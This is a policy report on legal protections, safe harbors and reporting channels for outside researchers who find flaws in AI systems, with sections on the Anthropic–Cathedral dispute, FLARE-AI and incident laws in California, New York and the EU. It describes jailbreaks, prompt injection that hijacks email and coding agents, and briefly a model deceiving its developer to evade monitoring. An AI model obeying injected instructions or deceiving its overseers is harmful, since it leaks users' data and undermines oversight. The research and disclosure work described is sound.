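Outside researchers who would report a flaw may never look for one if they could lose their accounts or be sued for looking. Developers write their terms of service to stop misuse, but the terms usually also forbid things safety researchers have to do, such as getting a model to produce hate speech to test its safeguards.

### What a researcher risks

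The most likely penalty is a suspended account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers. In one public case, the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. An academic could also lose access to an account she needs for unrelated work.

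Lawsuits are less likely but could be far more expensive. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US company can sue someone who uses its computers without authorization or beyond what it authorized. A developer could argue that a jailbreak does this, although the legal analysis is complicated for attacks on AI models. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works, and a developer could argue that its safeguards are such a lock. OpenAI made a related argument when the New York Times sued it, trying to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

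Both laws can also lead to criminal charges. Under section 1201, a violation is criminal only if it is willful and for commercial advantage or private gain, so a security company has more to fear than a university. In some jurisdictions, knowingly prompting a model for certain kinds of image is itself a crime, so a researcher who tested whether Grok still produced sexual images of minors could be breaking the law even with xAI's permission.

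### What US law protects

In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Its policy covers testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, when the researcher uses the results mainly to promote security or safety.

That wording fits an assistant that leaks its user's email. It fits much less well when a hiring model marks down applicants from one group, because nobody has broken into anything. Jailbreaks that produce hate speech are somewhere in between. Ilona Cohen is the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations and had pressed the department for guidance on AI. She says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all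 AI research". The policy also leaves companies free to sue, and a later administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

Researchers have also sought protection under copyright law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, on the Copyright Office's recommendation. According to OlarteMoure's *AI security research under DMCA*, Jonathan Weiss proposed an exemption for investigating bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council (an industry coalition) and a group of academics supported the proposal.

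The US Copyright Office rejected the proposed exemption in October 2024. Mondaq's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions* reports that the office decided the researchers' problems came mainly from other parties' control of online platforms, not from copyright law. Ritti (2024), in *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*, quotes the office as calling section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies". The office was partly right, since an exemption would not stop a developer from closing a researcher's account, but it would have removed one possible ground for a lawsuit.

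The U.S. Copyright Office is considering a new round of exemptions under Section 1201. Its simplified renewal process covers only exemptions granted in the previous round, so anyone still seeking one for AI research had to file a new petition by August 24, 2026. The office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sorts the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7, 2026, to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Exemptions granted in this round will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

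### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers deal with the problem themselves by making two promises. One is a legal safe harbor, under which the developer would not take legal action over good-faith research. In the paper's draft wording, the developer agrees not to sue under section 1201, treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waives any terms of service that would forbid it. The developer would also agree to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if somebody else sues her.

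A technical safe harbor is a developer's promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for research on model flaws, and to restore any it suspends by mistake. Both promises cover every kind of output that the developer's usage policy forbids, so they would protect research on bias as well as security.

In return, the researcher must report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users or disrupting systems. If she comes across other people's data, she must stop testing, report the problem immediately and delete her copies.

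These promises would give researchers little protection if the developer could decide afterwards that the research had not been in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this, and the paper treats removing that discretion as the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. If the developer sued anyway, an independent court would decide, but the researcher would have to justify her conduct there and pay a lawyer.

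To protect researchers' accounts, Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities, nonprofits or government bodies decide who gets protected access. The developer would give each organization API keys, and the organization would authorize its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues propose starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program through which developers already give researchers computing credits.

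Organizations might be cautious about vouching for researchers. If a university vouches for 200 researchers, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of misusing the access in a given year, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. If one case of misuse could end the whole university's access, the university would probably vouch for few people and turn away the most provocative projects. The developer could reduce this problem by giving each researcher a separate key and cutting off only the offender.

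Vouching also does little for unaffiliated hobbyists, and a developer could choose only friendly partners. The paper's alternative is an appeals process with published criteria and decisions and, ideally, independent reviewers. Anyone can appeal, but an appeal helps only after the developer has suspended the account.

### How much research the risks prevent

The paper's evidence that researchers hold back comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. They described people who waited to see what happened to others before starting, studied text because images seemed riskier, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone the risks deterred completely, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But they were also seeking protection for their own work, and people who have had trouble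 with a company are more likely to talk about it, both of which could make the problem look larger.

Researchers' choice of models is a little more informative. In 2024 most of this research concerned OpenAI's models or Meta's open-weight Llama models. Fear of suspension may explain part of Llama's popularity, since testing it requires no account, but open-weight models are also easier to study closely.

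Supporters of the copyright exemption gave the government specific examples of researchers who had run into technical barriers, according to Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter Class 4 HPC and Joint Academic Researchers* (2024). The examples are on the public record, so they are easier to check than private conversations. They aren't fully independent of the safe harbor paper, because Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote that paper, was one of the academics involved. They also don't show how many researchers gave up.

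Some researchers are clearly not deterred, including those in Happe and Cito's review who openly described bypassing a model's safeguards. The risk seems real but uneven, and its size is uncertain. A survey that included people who had dropped a project would be much better evidence than a count of published papers, which leaves out abandoned work.

### HackerOne's framework and developers' terms

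On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard legal promise for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not take legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work. The promise applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls. The announcement doesn't mention account suspension, so researchers can't count on the framework to protect them from it.

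Like the 2024 proposal, HackerOne's guidance for companies doesn't let a company alone decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Under the guidance, the company and the researcher should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. The company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. But the guidance doesn't name anyone with the power to settle the dispute.

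New programs on HackerOne get its older safe harbor for security research by default, but each company has to opt in to the AI version. A company that opts in gets a badge on its program page and can switch the protection off only through HackerOne's staff. Opting in does not change which products a program covers, so a company could display the badge while leaving its main model out. HackerOne names no adopters in its announcement and lists Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs only as customers.

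Developers' terms differ in what they protect. In the 2024 comparison by Longpre and colleagues, Anthropic's and Meta's safe harbors covered only traditional security problems, and Midjourney had none. OpenAI's covered security and some academic research on model safety. The company added the protection for safety research after reading an early draft of the paper's proposal, which suggests that researchers can persuade a developer to change its terms, although the paper found the new wording somewhat ambiguous. The paper found a process for appealing account suspensions only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

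Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quoted it in 2026, defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Read literally, that excludes an academic who also wants to publish. The Justice Department's definition also requires a researcher to access the computer "solely" for testing or repair, but it allows other uses of the results as long as the main one is to promote security or safety. OpenAI says on its disclosure page that it values "hackers acting in good faith", but the page makes no promise not to sue and refers readers to the bug bounty's rules. OpenAI also selects and commissions outside testers, which gives them clear permission but leaves OpenAI in control of what they study.

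### Anthropic and Cathedral

A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge whether researchers acted in good faith. Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by four former staff members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic's systems under the company's bug bounty. Its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways in through business software made by other companies. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), they reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about advanced models. These were ordinary software vulnerabilities, but the same dispute over researchers' conduct could arise with model flaws.

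Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic user account records. It said the researchers never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights, and had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Anthropic also thought Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications. In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

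Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice. It also told the affected software vendors and did not name them publicly. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside vendors better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

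Both sides' accounts can be partly true. Cathedral found a real weakness and reported it, but it may have looked at more than it needed to. Anthropic's policy allows only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, and the 2024 proposal would have required Cathedral to stop as soon as it reached other people's data. The two companies could probably determine from their logs whether it did. Logs matter even more with autonomous agents, since an agent may open files its operator never meant it to read.

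Both companies have reasons to present the facts in their own favor. Anthropic was embarrassed, while Cathedral sells security tools to government agencies and benefits from alarm about weak defenses. If Anthropic alone decides whether Cathedral acted in good faith, it is judging a dispute in which it is a party. An independent reviewer who could read both sets of logs would be fairer to Cathedral and make a finding against the company more believable.

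Even a generous promise from Anthropic would not have protected Cathedral completely, because the weaknesses were in other companies' products and Anthropic can't authorize attacks on those. HackerOne's AI framework would not have applied either, because the agents attacked business software. Cathedral can bear that risk better than most finders, since it has raised $160 million from investors. A graduate student whom Anthropic publicly accused of breaking its rules would be in a much weaker position.

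### Whether protection would shelter misuse

Critics worry that criminals would call themselves researchers to avoid punishment. The legal safe harbor in the 2024 proposal addresses this well because protection depends on what someone did, which a court can judge afterwards. A person who used a jailbreak to commit fraud and never reported it would not qualify. The safe harbor also covers only the developer's own civil claims, so prosecutors could still charge that person.

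The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbor, because a developer has to decide about an account before it knows what the user will do next. Suppose a developer suspends 1,000 accounts for attempted jailbreaks. Twenty belong to researchers and 980 to people with bad intentions, and everyone appeals. If reviewers judge 95 percent of each group correctly, they restore 19 researchers' accounts and 49 of the others, so most restored accounts belong to people with bad intentions.

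Vouching improves these numbers. If appeals required a sponsor, and all 20 researchers but only 40 of the others could find one, the same reviewers would restore the accounts of 19 researchers and two of the others. However, real researchers without a sponsor would stay locked out.

A developer that promises not to suspend researchers' accounts can still use filters to block dangerous answers while they test. For most flaws, such as bias or abusive language, a few wrongly restored accounts would do little damage, and broad protection seems worth that risk. But a single successful attempt to get instructions for biological weapons could be disastrous, so developers have good reason to insist on vetting people before they test for this, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their private jailbreak bounties.

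## What happens to reports sent to developers, and plans for shared reporting

Many AI companies have no channel for reporting flaws, so even a researcher with permission to look for them may have nowhere to send her findings. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36 percent). Only 48 (18 percent) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

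### What companies agree to receive

Piao and colleagues took the companies from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a research firm whose customers use the lists to choose what to buy. For each company, they searched the main bounty platforms, the web, the company's own site and the standard file where websites list a security contact. They may have missed some channels, and two of the 96 companies may have shut down. But a channel that researchers can't find after repeated checks is of little use to someone who comes across a flaw by chance.

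About 40 percent of the companies ran a bounty program, 16 percent accepted reports without paying, and 8 percent gave only a contact address. Model developers were much more likely than the rest to have a reporting channel. Only 8 percent of them had none, compared with 68 percent of companies selling data science platforms. The overall share of companies without a channel therefore overstates how hard it is to report flaws in the best-known chatbots. It better reflects the many smaller products through which people also use AI.

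The largest group, 115 companies, had a reporting channel but did not mention AI in their policies. Such companies may still act on AI reports. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has patched some AI vulnerabilities, including a prompt injection, although its policy did not mention them. But a finder can't know beforehand whether such a company will consider her report. Only seven companies rejected all AI reports. Another eight, including OpenAI, excluded AI problems from their bounties but accepted reports of them through a separate, unpaid channel.

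The table shows how often policies that named a particular problem accepted or excluded it.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extraction of the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small because so few policies mention AI. They are also already dated, because Piao and colleagues followed changes only until August 2025, before OpenAI opened its public safety bounty. Even so, companies usually accept a flaw described by the security rule it breaks, and often exclude one described by how the model misbehaves. Someone who reports the email leak as "unauthorized access to private messages" has a better chance of having the report accepted than someone who calls it a jailbreak, even if both send the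 same evidence.

Google excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because preventing all of them "may be completely infeasible". The first reason is convincing when someone tricks a chatbot into being rude to him, but not when he uses the answer to hurt somebody else. The second is a good reason not to promise a complete fix, but a company can still want to hear about the worst cases, as the private bounties for universal jailbreaks show.

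Companies gave other reasons for excluding AI flaws in general. Eight wanted evidence of a real effect on security, seven considered the behavior normal for a model, and five objected that finders could not reproduce the result consistently. Four thought the risk was low, and two, including OpenAI, argued that they could not fix such problems directly. Poor reproducibility is a real difficulty, but it is a better reason to ask for more evidence than to refuse to review reports.

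These exclusions cover much of what goes wrong in public. Piao and colleagues matched companies in their sample to about 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the entries, but only 5 percent of companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of failures that make good stories, but that alone can't explain such a wide gap.

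### How developers respond

Developers that have a channel for reports do not always answer them. In June 2025, two Microsoft researchers began telling AI providers about a flaw that let someone watching a user's encrypted traffic guess the topic of a conversation with a chatbot. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) reports that OpenAI and xAI fixed the flaw in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated follow-ups. The researchers published their findings in November.

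McDonald and Bar Or write that they notified 28 providers, but they had tested 28 models from only 11 providers, so they may have counted models by mistake. Four repairs would be 14 percent of 28 providers or 36 percent of 11. Either figure is low given that they worked for one of the largest software companies and its security response center helped them contact the other providers. A student writing from a personal email address would probably have heard back from fewer.

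The makers of AI email agents responded less well. In 2026 researchers told 67 vendors that prompt injection could hijack their products. Twenty-two acknowledged the problem, including all four makers of the frameworks programmers use to build such agents, but only 18 of the 63 makers of finished applications. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, but the vendors hadn't fixed those vulnerabilities when the researchers published. The researchers kept the numbers secret to avoid showing attackers which products to try, which meant that customers couldn't use them for the time being either.

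Some vendors reply promptly but deny that anything is wrong. *Takedown* (2025) describes 15 security issues that researchers reported to makers of AI coding agents. The vendors fixed two and assigned them CVE numbers, and already knew about two more. They refused to fix some of the others, which they considered intended behavior, largely because the user triggers the attack. But the user may do so just by asking the agent to search the web or copy a software project, which is what people buy such agents for. Making that request does not mean agreeing to whatever a stranger has hidden in the page or project.

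Web hosting companies are similarly reluctant. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), based on interviews with 24 people, examines why they often leave reported vulnerabilities unrepaired. The companies were usually reachable, but they often saw the vulnerability as somebody else's responsibility. Reports of flaws in an AI application built on another company's model can meet the same response, because the application's maker can blame the model and the model's developer can blame how the application uses it.

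Even a developer that pays for a report may not tell its customers about the flaw. The security researcher Aonan Guan reported flaws in AI coding tools to Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three paid bounties, but at first none assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, so customers had no official notice that they had been at risk. Anthropic assigned a CVE number in a later case.

These cases don't show how developers treat reports in general. Each involves a few flaws found by researchers who planned to publish, and a company has more reason to reply to them than to an ordinary user. But counting replies can also make companies look less active than they are, because, as Cattell and colleagues acknowledge, a vendor sometimes rejects a report without discussion and then quietly fixes the problem.

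### Letting someone else judge the dispute

A finder who thinks a company has wrongly rejected her report can usually do little except complain in public. Cattell and colleagues want to give her a right of appeal. Under their framework, the developer first publishes a description of the whole system, including any filters around the model, which states what the system is for and how well it should work. These promises should be measurable where possible. For example, the maker of a malware detector might promise to flag no more than one harmless file in 1,000. The developer also lists the known problems that it doesn't expect to fix within a year.

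The finder then submits example inputs and outputs and argues that they break one of the promises. The developer checks whether the examples support the claim and whether the problem is within the stated scope. The finder can appeal any rejection to a panel of independent adjudicators.

The panel is most useful in disputes over statistics. Suppose a finder shows 40 cases in which a hiring model marked down qualified women. The developer replies that its records of two million applications show no such pattern, but that it can't release them because they contain personal data. The panel could examine the records in confidence. If the records supported the developer, the finder would have an answer from someone other than the company she accused. If they didn't, the panel would recognize the flaw, and the developer would be expected to start repairing it.

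Cattell and colleagues also want software to check reports by rerunning the finder's examples. This would help with flaws that appear only occasionally. If a flaw appears once in 200 attempts, rerunning the prompt 600 times has about a 95 percent chance of triggering it at least once. The developer would keep the examples and rerun them on later versions to catch old flaws that came back.

The framework does not require developers to join, and those whose rejections of reports are most doubtful have the least reason to. Cattell and colleagues expect finders and developers to settle most cases between themselves, as they do in the CVE system. That may be optimistic, because people can usually agree more easily on whether a program lets an intruder read a file than on whether a model is biased.

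### What the pilot showed

The 2024 OLMo contest at DEF CON tested parts of this framework. Participants submitted 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024).

Reviewing the reports was hard work, and McGregor and colleagues compare each one to a small scientific paper that needs its own peer review. The judges sent most reports back after quick initial checks, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic flaw. They started paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for evidence of a wider problem. By the end of the first day they had stopped paying the $50 for jailbreaks, because participants could produce them in bulk.

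Participants did learn to write better reports. One security engineer began by submitting single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges turned them down. After several conversations with them, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and he earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. But they admit that the event depended on talking to participants in person, which a developer with users around the world can't easily do.

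The automatic records worked well because the software kept every prompt and answer, so nobody could run thousands of attempts and submit only the failures. The judges also learned from the reports that OLMo's safety filter was more permissive than they had expected. When the filter caught a dangerous request, it resent the request to the model with an added instruction to refuse, but the model didn't always refuse. The organizers had not told participants how the filter worked, and a finder without such information could easily blame the model for a fault in the system around it.

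The pilot was a much weaker test of independent judgment. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes, and Longpre and colleagues later wrote that the event had such a panel. But by the organizers' own account, the judges represented OLMo's safety program, and other staff helped participants present their case to the judges. The documentation was also unusual. The organizers deliberately made claims about OLMo that it could not meet, which gave participants many claims to disprove, whereas a company selling a model has reason to promise less.

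### FLARE-AI and the trouble with many forms

Cattell and colleagues' framework deals mainly with one finder and one developer, but many flaws affect several developers, each with its own reporting form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and public databases for their paper on FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form. The systems' forms had from seven to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, although people who receive reports said they needed to know this to decide what to handle first.

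Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People who find flaws wanted a short reporting form because a long one would discourage people from reporting, while developers wanted enough detail to trace the flaw to a particular version and product.

FLARE-AI is meant to satisfy both groups by including only relevant questions. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, her answers determine which questions come next. She must complete only six fields but can fill in up to 30.

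The system then suggests recipients based on the models she has named. It can send the report to developers, coordination centers and incident databases in a machine-readable format. She chooses who gets it, or she can download it and send it herself. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its own servers.

There is little evidence of how well the system works in practice. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to improvements, such as letting people answer "unknown" when they aren't sure which model they used. Longpre and colleagues give no figures for reports sent since then, and leave it to future research to measure whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs. Several organizations have committed to connecting their own systems to it, but developers can still ignore reports that their systems accept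 automatically.

### One flaw in four models

Suppose a researcher finds that the same hidden instructions make email assistants built on four different models forward private messages. Three are hosted models from competing developers. The fourth is an open-weight model that dozens of businesses have built into their own products.

Without a shared system, she has to find four reporting channels. If each developer has an 8 percent chance of having no channel, as Piao and colleagues' figure for model developers suggests, there is a 28 percent chance that at least one of the four has none. She also has to describe the flaw four times, in different terms. One developer might accept it as a prompt injection, another might send her to a form for offensive content, and a third might call it intended behavior because the user asked the assistant to read the message. If she gives up after the first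 reply, the other developers may never hear about the flaw.

With FLARE-AI, she could send one report to all four developers and to CERT/CC. If she tells each recipient who else has the report, the third developer will also have more reason to repair the flaw, because once she publishes, customers will be able to see if its competitors repaired it and it didn't.

The hosted models and the open-weight model still need different timetables. Suppose the hosted developers finish their repairs on days 5, 40 and 85, and the open-weight developer has a new version ready on day 30. The open-weight developer doesn't know everyone who is running the old version, so it has to announce the new one publicly. If it explains the flaw on day 30, attackers can use the details against one hosted model for ten days and another for 55. If it waits until day 85 to announce the new version, businesses using the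 open-weight model go without an available repair for 55 days.

The best compromise is probably to release the new version on day 30, with a warning that the old one can leak email, and withhold the method until day 85. Businesses could then install the new version or disconnect the assistant from their mail. Attackers would learn that a flaw exists and could compare the two versions for clues, so the slowest hosted developer should hurry once the warning is out. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can negotiate these dates better than the researcher can, because it can ask all four developers about their progress.

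The open-weight model also preserves evidence, because an adjudicator could still test the researcher's original claim on the old version after the hosted models have changed. That test would not prove that the hosted models had behaved the same way.

The businesses that adapted the open-weight model are the hardest to reach. FLARE-AI does not yet trace a flaw from a model into the products other companies build on it, and Longpre and colleagues list this as future work. Piao and colleagues suggest that application makers either pass relevant reports to the developer of the underlying model or state publicly which models they use. Naming the models would take almost no effort and would let the researcher work out whom to warn.

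### Sharing between developers

Developers could also warn each other, most obviously through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Longpre and colleagues consulted someone from the Forum but found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could well have the same flaw. Confidential sharing would leave little public trace, so developers may share more than outsiders can see.

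Developers gain from an exchange only if others contribute. Suppose four developers each receive ten reports a year, and each report describes a different flaw that all four developers' models have. Each developer knows about ten flaws if they all keep their reports to themselves, and 40 if they all share them. But a developer that takes the others' reports and withholds its own also knows about 40, while its competitors know about only 30. The others can't tell that it has withheld anything, because they don't know what it received.

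The finder can avoid this problem by sending her report to all four developers, since none of them can then gain an advantage by keeping it secret. This is a good reason to prefer a system like FLARE-AI to a club of developers for flaws that outsiders find. Such a system also reaches developers who don't belong to the Forum. When a developer's own staff find a flaw, there is no outside finder to report it, so sharing still depends on the developers' goodwill.

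### Leaks, workload and flaws without a repair

Sending a report to more people makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the risk is about 4 percent with four recipients and 18 percent with 20. A successful shared system would also tempt attackers looking for unrepaired flaws. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports, though the copies in recipients' inboxes remain exposed. Its design also lets developers get the technical details while incident databases receive only public information. For most flaws, a 4 percent risk of a leak is not a good enough reason to leave three developers unaware of the flaw.

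Workload is a more serious objection. Suppose finders send 1,000 reports a month through a shared system, each to five recipients, and every recipient spends half an hour on a first check. That takes 2,500 staff hours a month. If a coordinator first spends half an hour checking each report and passes only the 200 credible ones to the five recipients, the total falls to 1,000 hours. Security researchers also warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports, with slightly different prompts, could flood the system. They suggested software that groups reports by meaning instead of matching exact copies.

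Overloaded staff also miss good reports. In *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), researchers told ordinary web services that links in their text messages were exposing users' data. The operators of 132 web domains never responded. The researchers included detailed steps and a video or other evidence with every report, but one provider eventually explained that it was "overwhelmed with the volume of scam bug reports" and had mistaken their email for another scam.

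McGregor and colleagues recommend giving priority to people who have sent good reports before. That would save time, but it works badly with anonymous reporting, which FLARE-AI allows, and it makes newcomers wait longer. Automatic checks are fairer to newcomers because they test the evidence, regardless of who sent it. But they are easier to apply to a leak of private email than to a complaint about bias, which a person still has to read.

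Sharing is hardest to justify when nobody can repair the flaw, because each recipient learns a method that may work for years. But developers can often limit the damage without a full repair. The maker of an email assistant can require the user's approval before it sends anything, and a developer can check its records for signs that someone is using the method. They can take these steps only if they know about the flaw. A finder whose method could help people make weapons should not send it to the public databases. For the email leak, the databases should at least record that the flaw exists and which products it affects.

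## Reporting laws and protection for employees who speak up

When a developer's own staff find a flaw, outsiders usually learn of it only if the developer chooses to disclose it, a law requires a report, or an employee speaks up. California and the European Union have reporting laws for the most advanced models, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. These laws mostly apply after somebody has suffered serious harm, so they don't cover most flaws that developers find in testing.

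### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

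The law recognizes four kinds of incident. Two involve death or injury, one after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and the other after the developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophe, meaning a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

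The public learns little from these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual summary. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office doesn't have to review what they send.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarize their assessments of its catastrophic risks. They must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty for those that don't.

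Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and in March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that the two laws now share some key definitions.

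New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after identifying it, less time than California allows. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which also gives the 72-hour deadline. Reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law. That office can also approve federal rules as an alternative reporting standard, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

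The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which makes the Act broader than SB 53. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and the code adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

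| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from January 1, 2027 | Yes |
| Main events covered | Deaths, injuries, catastrophes and some deception by models | Similar to California | Deaths, other serious harm and breaches of fundamental rights laws |
| Who must be told | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
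| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| What developers publish | Safety frameworks and risk summaries | Safety plans | Summaries of frameworks and risk reports, where the code calls for them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

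Only the European penalty is large enough to worry a leading developer. In the earlier example of a flaw that did $10 million of harm a week, the developer saved $3 million a week by keeping its model online, so a single $1 million fine would not have changed its decision. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion. The Commission has been able to impose such fines on model developers since August 2, 2026.

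California may add to its rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the summer's incidents by reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps toward mandatory standards.

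The only federal measure is the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026, which promises internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. On December 3 Reuters reported that the six signatories had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled. An auditor might see records of flaws that the public never hears about, but the accord's main terms don't include a duty to report them.

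### One flaw that has harmed nobody

Suppose a developer's testers discover that hidden instructions can make its email assistant forward private messages. They search the company's records and find that nobody has exploited the flaw. The developer fixes it a month later.

SB 53 would not require a report because nobody died or was injured, there was no catastrophe, and the model did not deceive its developer. New York's law probably wouldn't require one either once it takes effect, because it shares SB 53's definitions. The EU AI Act would not require a report because the flaw has not yet led to any of the harms the act lists. The White House accord would not require one either.

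European law could start to apply as soon as a thief used the flaw. Even one forwarded message might breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. A separate EU rule gives companies 72 hours to report most personal data breaches to regulators. SB 53 would still not apply, even if thousands of messages leaked, unless the leak led to a catastrophe.

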